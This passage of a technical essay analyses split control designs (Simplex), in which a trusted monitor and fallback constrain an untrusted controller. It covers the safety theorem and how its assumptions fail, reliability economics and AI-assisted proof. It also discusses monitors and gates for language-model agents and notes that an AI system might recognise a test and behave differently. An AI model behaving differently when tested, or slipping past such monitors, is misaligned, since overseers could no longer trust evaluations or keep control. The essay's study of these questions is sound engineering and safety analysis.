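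The agency then made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications part. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it dropped the planned second round for physical systems but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis still lists supply chains as a possible application and describes automated systems with a "main controller, runtime monitor, and backup controller", which is a split design.

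ARIA's current funding is for security-critical software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), set aside £20 million for three to six building teams and one team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers try to break the result for one, and the last week is for review. Building teams can still apply on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

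Software of this kind could make an ordering gate harder to bypass. A proof could show that the program never lets the recorded position exceed 1,000, but not that customers will never want more than 140 units a week. How far proofs can cover such facts about the world is disputed.

HASH has continued its supply-chain work and planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* in May, Vilkinsons (2026) reported working with chemical and pharmaceutical firms and sought partners in other industries, but gave no results from the pilots.

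## What can be proved about a split design

The safety claims for Simplex and related designs all rest on one theorem. Its proof is a few lines long and doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works. The difficulty is in the assumptions about the plant, its model and the trusted part.

### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the set of states within the safe limits and R the recoverable region. Suppose the plant is in state x at one of the monitor's checks and receives the command u. Let P(x, u) be the set of states that the model allows it to pass through before the next check, and E(x, u) the set of states it could be in at that check. The theorem has four assumptions:

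1. The plant starts in the recoverable region: x₀ ∈ R.
2. The model bounds the plant's real behaviour: the plant stays in P(x, u) between checks and is in E(x, u) at the next one.
3. The monitor decides correctly and in time. It lets u through only if P(x, u) ⊆ S and E(x, u) ⊆ R. Otherwise the fallback's command b takes effect.
4. The fallback works: for every x in R, P(x, b) ⊆ S and E(x, b) ⊆ R.

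It follows that the plant stays in S for ever, whatever the untrusted controller does.

The proof is by induction on the checks. At the first check, the plant is in R by assumption 1. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the monitor lets the untrusted command through, then by assumption 3 every state the model allows before the next check is in S, and every state it allows at that check is in R. If the fallback acts instead, assumption 4 gives the same result. By assumption 2, the real plant behaves as the model allows, so it stays in S until the next check and is in R at that check. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues for Black-Box Simplex has the same form, except that a stored safe sequence of commands replaces the recoverable region.

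If the monitor can't see every command, the conditions in assumption 3 have to hold for all the commands the controller could send. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove a theorem of this kind for *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. Their monitor switches to the fallback unless the plant would stay in the recoverable region for two checking intervals under any possible commands. The extra interval gives the fallback, which runs on its own schedule, time to start. With a check every 0.1 seconds, requiring two intervals instead of one lowers the switching threshold for the unstable example plant (x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1) from 0.81 to 0.64.

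Desai and colleagues also prove that several split designs can run side by side if no two of them control the same output. Their surveillance drone had one for planning its route, one for following it and one for landing before the battery ran out.

### How the assumptions fail

Suppose the example plant actually obeys x′ = 1.2x + u. A full push can then hold it only up to x = 0.83, but a monitor that uses the old equation still classifies 0.9 as recoverable, because its calculations are correct for the wrong model. If the fallback takes over at 0.9, x keeps growing, at first by 0.08 a second, and the plant is lost.

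Engineers can allow for such errors in advance by treating the unknown part of the drift as a disturbance of up to 0.2. They then certify only the states up to 0.8, all of which are recoverable in the real plant. They can also test the model while the plant runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, which generates monitors from a verified model, with a proof that the monitors are correct. These monitors check the controller's commands, as a Simplex monitor does, and also check whether the plant is behaving as the model allows. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains how a robot's monitor tests whether the model could have produced the current sensor readings from the previous ones.

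A small error can escape this test. If the example plant is at 0.5 and receives no push, the old equation predicts 0.553 after 0.1 seconds, and the real plant reaches 0.564. A sensor accurate to 0.05 can't show the difference. Timing is also a problem. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuator, but it can detect a wrong model only from the plant's motion, and by then the fallback may be too late.

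A fault can also make an accurate model wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives the example of a rod-balancing cart with a damaged wheel. The damage increases friction, so the ellipsoid that engineers calculated for the undamaged cart may no longer be safe. RSimplex adds a second monitor, which compares the plant's motion with the motion the model predicts for the commands sent. The difference estimates the fault's effect, and this estimate stays accurate even if the untrusted controller sends random commands. The system switches to the fallback when the estimate is larger than normal disturbances could cause, or when the plant is about to leave its safety envelope.

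The RSimplex fallback uses an estimate of this kind to cancel part of the fault's effect. Because the cancellation is imperfect, the plant may stray from its ideal path by a distance ε, so the engineers move the switching boundary inwards by ε. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged plant then stays within its limits. They also simulated an aircraft's pitch control and tripled the disturbances at varying times. The monitor detected the change within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 percent of 5,000 runs.

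This proof assumes that the engineers know an upper bound on the effect of any fault, that faults do not follow one another too quickly, and that the sensors and actuators keep working. The theorem therefore does not cover a seized valve, although valves and sensors accounted for 98 percent of the failure probability in the earlier shutdown system example. Allowing for larger faults also narrows the range in which the plant can operate. If a fault can add 0.5 to x′, the example plant is recoverable only between −0.5 and 0.5, and if a fault can add 1, the plant is recoverable only at the set point.

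The trusted part can also fail to meet the assumptions of the proof. The theorem in *SOTER* requires the monitor to run on schedule, but the test software relied on operating-system timers, and Desai and colleagues left using a real-time operating system to future work. They also assumed accurate position estimates, known obstacles and no wind.

Some tasks may have no fallback to make assumptions about. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) notes that no single safe controller necessarily exists for agents that work on engineering files, such as designs and simulation results. Gates for language-model agents can also guarantee less than they seem to. He and Yu say that their panel of reviewing models enforces its voting procedure, but that its judgement of what an action means remains probabilistic. Misra and colleagues say that ADMITBench borrows the separation between trusted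 and untrusted parts but does not inherit the formal guarantees.

The set S can be wrong even when all four assumptions hold. Suppose corrosion has weakened the gas vessel from the first section so that it would burst at 9.5 bar. A split design with a limit of 10 bar would let the pressure rise to 9.8 bar, as the theorem allows. Or suppose that shutting the feed valve raises the pressure in the supply pipe, and nobody listed a burst pipe as a hazard. The fallback would then cause the accident. The monitor can't detect either error, because it checks the plant against the same incomplete list of limits.

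Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a verified property of a learned component gives practical assurance only if someone has connected that property to the requirements of the whole system. They count writing adequate specifications among the open research problems.

### Safety without service

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the plant will produce anything, since a monitor that rejects every command satisfies it. It also doesn't guarantee that the untrusted controller will ever regain control. For that, Desai and colleagues need a further condition, which is that from any recoverable state, the fallback must bring the plant within a finite time to a region where control can safely return. Their safety proof doesn't use this condition, so a system that lacks it may stay in its fallback mode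 indefinitely and still be safe.

When interrupting service is dangerous, as in a power grid or a medicine supply, engineers have to include continued service in the safe limits. The recoverable region then shrinks and may disappear, as it did in the ordering example once weekly demand could exceed 200 units.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof on paper can omit a condition without anyone noticing. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, uses a proof assistant called PVS to prove a general rule for Simplex designs. It describes the plant and both controllers as hybrid programs, which combine a computer's separate steps with the continuous motion of a physical system.

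Engineers who want to apply the rule choose a switching condition, which the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and a handover condition, which describes the states from which the fallback can take over. They then have to prove three things about their own plant:

- At the start, the plant is within its safe limits and meets the switching condition or the handover condition.
- While the untrusted controller runs under the monitor, the plant stays within its limits, and whenever the switching condition fails, the handover condition holds.
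- From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the plant within its limits for as long as it runs.

PVS has already checked that these three results imply safety for the whole system, so nobody has to repeat that part of the proof.

The example in the paper is a vehicle that must stay at least a distance D from a wall at position W. The untrusted controller can accelerate by any amount up to A, and the fallback brakes at A. If s is the vehicle's position and v its speed, the monitor has to allow for full acceleration until the next check and for braking after that. It can let the untrusted controller continue if

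s + vτ + Aτ²/2 + (v + Aτ)²/(2A) ≤ W − D.

At 10 metres per second, with A = 2 metres per second squared and a check every second, the vehicle needs 47 metres of room. With continuous checking, it would need 25 metres.

The interval between checks, τ, also has an upper limit. A vehicle that starts from rest and accelerates fully until the first check can still stop in time only if τ is at most √((W − D)/A), which is 7.1 seconds with 100 metres of room. Slagel and colleagues report that they discovered this limit while working through the proof.

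The proof covers any untrusted controller, including a neural network, as long as its acceleration stays within the stated bounds. It also assumes that the monitor knows the position and speed exactly and that the brakes deliver their full force immediately. The braking equation doesn't stop at zero speed, so the modelled vehicle can start reversing away from the wall. That doesn't violate the safety property, which concerns only the wall ahead, but a real vehicle that reversed might hit something behind it.

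Slagel and colleagues leave aside the difficulties of industrial use. Their proof covers a mathematical model of the system, not the code that would run in a vehicle. But Platzer reports that a chain of theorem provers has carried guarantees from a model to an executable program. The tool behind that work, KeYmaera X, has also helped verify railway systems and ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

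The NASA group's follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), adds a rule for handing control back safely. Engineers must also prove that the switching condition holds whenever the system allows a return. A separate rule establishes that the system gets back to normal operation after a switch in at least one possible run, but not in every run. The paper applies the framework to three drone manoeuvres: following another drone, sidestepping oncoming traffic, and turning back before leaving permitted airspace.

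### Proofs and failure rates

The theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, the plant stays within its limits". A safety integrity level (SIL) concerns how often real equipment fails. To get from one to the other, engineers need a probability for each assumption:

P(limits exceeded) ≤ P(bad start) + P(wrong model) + P(monitor fails) + P(fallback fails).

The safety function from the earlier section fails on 0.88 percent of demands because of worn hardware. A flawless proof of its software would not change that figure, since the proof assumes that the valve closes. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the model used in the proof is wrong in a way that matters, the upper bound on the chance of failure rises to 1.88 percent. Engineers can estimate the hardware figure from records of valve failures, but they rarely have comparable records for models. Proofs are still useful because they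 address design errors, which formulas for worn hardware leave out.

A design therefore doesn't qualify for a safety grade just by being called Simplex. Two plants with identical diagrams can get different grades because one tests its equipment less often. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) points out that safety standards apply to a system's whole life cycle and to the safety argument for that particular system. The value of a Simplex wrapper depends on which dangers its monitor detects, how fast it switches, what the fallback can do and how independent the parts are. The paper's architecture for learned models of physical systems can hand over to a Simplex fallback, but the paper doesn't assign a grade to any part of it.

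### The dispute over advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees of this kind to powerful AI systems. Dalrymple was already at ARIA, where he directed the programme described in the last section. The proposal combines a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it won't. In the theorem's terms, the world model supplies P and E, and the specification supplies S. One of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, is a split design. Its monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety requirements takes over if they don't.

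One argument for proofs is that testers can miss rare failures, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. They also note that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later cut that rate to below 0.4 percent.

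Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the proofs to hold there too. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults but had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

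Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also require detailed data about that body. Dickson accepts that AI will help write proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling.

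One commenter on the essay replies that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their paper suggests DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires a list of forbidden sequences and a check on the machine, but not a simulated body. The reply works for known dangers, though a harmful sequence missing from the list would get through, as would any other unlisted hazard.

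Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and offer three answers. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But at one step a second, a 99 percent chance of a safe year requires ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one error in a million hours. Engineers can establish such rates for some hardware, but it is unclear how anyone could do so for a model of society.

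Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's own model might be unreadable and a verifier needs one that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this tension for models of human behaviour. They suggest specifying a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, just as the Simplex theorem covers every command the untrusted controller could send. But if the range is too wide, the verifier will reject every action.

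Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't strengthen the resulting guarantee.

A separate problem is that "harm" has no agreed definition, so it is harder to specify than a pressure limit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

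Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defects or backdoors. He concludes that proofs would require continuous physical inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that attackers have broken formally verified systems through their hardware. They describe a plan to build systems from simple components, such as sensors and chips, that come with their own proofs and reveal tampering.

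The two sides disagree less about industrial plants. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile in software that runs power stations and water treatment works. Dalrymple and colleagues would use rigorous models for engineered parts and weaker ones for people and institutions. A tank has few variables, well-understood physics and a valve that can close, so engineers can test most of the theorem's assumptions. Nobody has yet defined the recoverable region or the fallback for an AI system that advises millions of people.

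The disagreement matters most for policy. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports verified software but argues that building only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Whether developers could comply with Tegmark's rule would depend on what counts as a bound. Dickson thinks rough estimates of failure rates are a reasonable aim, but doesn't expect proofs about the most serious threats in the near term.

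## What the split costs and when it pays

A split design can be provably safe and still be a poor investment. Its owner pays for a monitor and a fallback controller that don't increase output, and loses some output to their safety margins. Work on the trusted part also takes effort away from improving the main controller. Sha's case for the Simplex architecture starts from this last tradeoff.

### Dividing a fixed budget

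Sha assumes that complex programs are harder to make reliable, that the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and that every budget is finite. The University of Illinois lecture gives a formula for the probability that a program runs without failure for a time t:

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* explain that complexity here means the number of steps needed to verify the program, not the number it takes to run. A reused component adds none, which helps explain the appeal of backing up the Boeing 777's new flight software with control laws from the 747.

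The table compares four ways to spend a budget of 1, assuming k = 0.1 per year and a complex program with C = 1.

| Design | Probability of no failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 0.905 |
| Three complex programs under majority vote, a third of the budget each | 0.833 |
| A complex program and a backup of complexity 0.1, half the budget each | 0.996 |
| The simple program alone, with the whole budget | 0.990 |

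Voting does badly because each of the three programs gets only a third of the budget and so has a probability r of only 0.741 of working for the year. At least two of them work with probability 3r² − 2r³. In the third design, the complex program fails with probability 0.181 and the backup with probability 0.020, so both fail with probability 0.0036.

The simple program alone is almost as reliable as the two together, and it needs no switch. The complex program mainly adds output, so that extra output has to justify the split.

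Three voting programs on a shared budget are more reliable than a single program if the single program's chance of failure is below about 4.4 percent. With k = 0.001, voting cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 37,000, assuming the programs fail independently. The 0.996 for the complex program and its backup assumes both independent failures and a perfect switch. According to Foo, Sha acknowledged that neither condition is easy to achieve in practice.

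### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Knight and Leveson tested the first condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more.

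Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer considered only one of the two angles at which that happens. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities shared some faults.

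Voting would still have reduced failures. By the paper's counts, the average program failed 702 times in a million tests, while a randomly chosen group of three would have lacked a correct majority about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement for three times the work. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened only about once, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

Supporters of voting attacked the result. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misstated what the experiment did. They had originally concluded only that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the result may not carry over to other applications.

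Forty years later, the same pattern appeared in programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 percent.

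The two studies of the missile program disagree about why versions failed together. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, and thought the specification was sound. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Under either explanation, more versions written from the same specification will tend to fail in the same places. Price is becoming less of an obstacle. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing them.

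A split design has an advantage over voting here, because its fallback can leave out the hard parts of the main controller's problem. But the two may still rely on the same faulty sensor or the same wrong assumptions about the plant. If 5 percent of the main controller's failures also disabled the fallback, the pair's reliability would drop from 0.996 to 0.988. At 3.6 percent, the pair would do no better than the fallback alone.

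In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at very high reliability. Even for a single system, showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

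### A switch that misses failures

The switch has to detect that the complex program has failed and act in time. The table shows how the pair's reliability falls if the switch detects only some failures.

| Failures caught | Probability of no failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.996 |
| 99% | 0.995 |
| 95% | 0.988 |
| 90% | 0.979 |
| 48% | 0.905 |

At 48 percent, the company would have done equally well to spend the whole budget on the complex program.

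These figures also assume that the switch takes none of the budget. Suppose instead that its monitor is a program of complexity 0.1, like the backup, and needs its own share. If each of the three parts gets a third of the budget, the system works for the year with probability 0.985, and the best possible division raises this only to 0.986. The simple program alone, at 0.990, is now more reliable, so the only reason for the split is what the complex program produces.

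### Spurious trips

An untrusted controller that raises output by 3 percent adds the equivalent of 11 days of production a year. If each trip loses two days of production, five or six trips a year cancel the gain.

Some spurious trips come from faults in the trusted equipment. Suppose one channel (a sensor, a logic solver and a valve) causes a spurious trip once in ten years. If a company adds a second channel, so that either one can trip the plant, it gets a spurious trip about every five years. It can instead install three channels and require two to agree. If staff repair a faulty channel within three days and 5 percent of the faults affect all the channels, spurious trips drop to about one in 180 years.

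The three channels, which need two votes to trip the plant, protect it slightly less well than the two channels, either of which can trip it. With the failure rate and yearly tests assumed earlier for a shutdown function, the probability of failure on demand is 0.00072 for the three channels and 0.00053 for the two. The owner therefore buys the third set of equipment mainly to protect production.

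Other trips happen because the controller runs the plant close to the trip point. Suppose a gas vessel trips at 9.5 bar and its pressure is normally distributed around the set point with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. The monitor reads the pressure once a minute, the readings are independent, output is proportional to pressure, and each trip stops production for two days.

| Set point | Trips per year | Days lost to trips | Days gained over 8.5 bar |
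|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 bar | 0.15 | 0.3 | – |
| 8.6 bar | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 8.7 bar | 17 | 33 | 8.6 |

The first tenth of a bar barely pays for itself, and the second costs far more than it earns. Real readings are correlated over time, and large deviations are usually more common than a bell curve implies, so engineers would need the plant's own records to set the pressure. But the steep rise explains why operators stay well below a trip point even when reaching it wouldn't be dangerous. Seventeen trips a year would also put the shutdown function in high-demand mode, where the same equipment may be given a lower safety grade.

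A better controller is valuable because it reduces the variation. If it halved the standard deviation to 0.1 bar, the set point could rise to 9.0 bar with no more trips than before, for a gain of about 21 days a year.

### Output lost to cautious limits

The gap between the trip point and the true limit also reduces output. If the vessel's limit is 10 bar, the monitor trips the plant at 9.5 bar to allow for slow checks, slow valves and sensor errors. A faster valve that let engineers raise the trip point by 0.1 bar would add the equivalent of 4.3 days of output a year, whichever controller ran the plant.

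In the earlier example of five power lines, the same kind of margin kept a fifth of their combined capacity in reserve. In the railway example, poor data on a train's brakes added 17 percent to the distance it needed.

Sometimes the margin does not reduce performance. Foo reports Sha's observation that the high-performance controller is generally stable over a smaller range of states than the fallback, so the monitor need not restrict it. This would apply to a balancing rod, which works best near the centre of its range. It helps little with a vessel that is most profitable at its highest permitted pressure.

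### Equipment, tests and changes to the plant

The trusted computer may be the cheapest item to buy; the drone prototype described earlier used a hobbyist's board. A fully separate trusted part also needs its own sensors, cables, power supply and valves, and staff have to test and maintain all of them.

Testing the monitor takes more production time when the untrusted controller places more demands on it. In the earlier gas-drum example, ten times as many demands meant 36 tests a year instead of 3.6. If each test stops production for four hours, the lost time rises from about half a day a year to six days. A new controller that added 11 days of output a year but caused ten times as many demands would lose half of that gain to the extra testing alone.

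A split design can save money on certification. Suppose a company updates its controller every month and changes the plant once a year. If safety depends on the controller, engineers have to renew the safety case for all 13 changes. With a split, they renew it only for the change to the plant, provided that the controller's updates don't make the monitor intervene more often. Voting among several versions of the controller saves less. Foo points out that engineers have no way to ensure that the versions' faults are independent, and that DO-178B, a standard for aviation software, discourages the technique.

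The yearly change to the plant still needs careful work. The example tank has a trip point of 9.63 metres because its level can rise by at most 0.02 metres a second. If the company installs a larger pump that can raise it by 0.03, the trip point must drop to 9.47 metres. At the old setting, the level could reach 10.16 metres, over the 10-metre limit, even if every part of the trusted system worked as designed. Recalculating the trip point for a tank takes minutes. Chemical processes often have no precise model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment, and they might have to repeat those experiments if the process changes.

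### Proof gets cheaper

For a long time, the labor required for formal verification was a strong reason to keep the trusted part small. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof took about 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, so each person-year covered about 435 lines. At that rate, verifying the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear station would take 70 to 90 person-years, and verifying the station's control software would take more than 1,100.

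AI has changed these figures. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *lf-lean* reports another Theorem project, in which AI translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language to another. People spent about two days on the project, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years to do it by hand.

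The properties proved for the libraries are narrower than seL4's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors in 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor and operating system. A monitor needs more than that, because one that never crashes could still fail to protect the tank if its trip point is wrong.

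*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's AI agents proved properties closer to a program's purpose, namely security guarantees for the code behind the messaging service Signal. As in the earlier sorting example, the agents can work however they like, because a small trusted checker accepts only valid results. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. But relying on the result means trusting about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's code.

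An error in that trusted layer can make a valid proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying and modelling. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are concrete. Asked to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, one AI tool restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies the first equation, so the false claim became provable. Inadequate overflow protection for a tank could pass verification in the same way if its specification assumed that the inlet valve closed instantly.

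The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program with random inputs exposed a memory error in the runtime, the program's supporting code.

Easier proofs leave most of the split's other drawbacks unchanged. They don't shorten a valve's closing time, free a stuck gauge, reduce the number of tests or raise a trip point that was set low to allow for a slow sensor. Perfect software would hardly change the failure probability of the shutdown function analysed earlier, because the valve accounted for most of it. AI can redo the proof after the plant changes, but somebody still has to measure the changed plant.

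Cheaper proof may even weaken the case for a split. If the same budget bought ten times as much effort, the reliability of a complex program would rise from 0.905 to 0.990, and a complex program with a simple backup would reach 0.99996. The split's advantage would shrink from nine percentage points to one, while its sensors, valves and spurious trips would cost as much as before. This applies to software that can be proved to meet a specification. For a neural network or a language-model agent, often nobody can write down what correct behaviour is, so a trusted part with physical limits remains more practical to verify.

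### When to split

The reliability model roughly estimates how much simpler the trusted part has to be. Suppose the complex program, the monitor and the fallback each get a third of the budget, and the monitor and fallback are equally complex.

| Complexity of monitor and of fallback, relative to the main program | Probability of no failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 |
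| 0.76 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.883 |

A single program with the whole budget scores 0.905. The split therefore does worse than a single program if its trusted parts are more than about three-quarters as complex as the controller, and does much better only if they are at most about a tenth as complex. The exact thresholds depend on k, and nobody can measure complexity this precisely.

A monitor's simplicity depends on its safety task as well as on the length of its program. Wassyng and colleagues distinguish the complexity of a problem, defined as that of its simplest complete version, from the complexity of a program written to solve it. Good programmers can reduce only the second. Keeping a reactor at full power is a complex problem, but comparing its pressure with a fixed limit is simple. Deciding whether an agent may delete a backup can require as much understanding of the situation as the agent's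 own work, in which case a separate monitor has no advantage in simplicity.

The plant also needs a fallback. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each used two programs, with no third to break a tie. When the programs for Swedish railway signals disagreed, the signals turned red. When the programs for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 disagreed, the system disconnected, and the pilots could land safely using backup procedures. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because a safe response was available. For a power grid or a medicine supplier, the fallback has to keep the service running, which makes the trusted part more complex.

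If the safety task is much simpler than the control task and a fallback exists, the remaining test is financial. The split pays when

extra output > output lost to margins and trips + cost of equipment, tests and re-verification,

with the simple controller running alone as the baseline. The gas vessel could pass easily, since steadier pressure is worth 21 days of production a year. A pump that fills a tank once a week probably wouldn't, because a float switch and a simple timer would already do nearly everything its owner needs.
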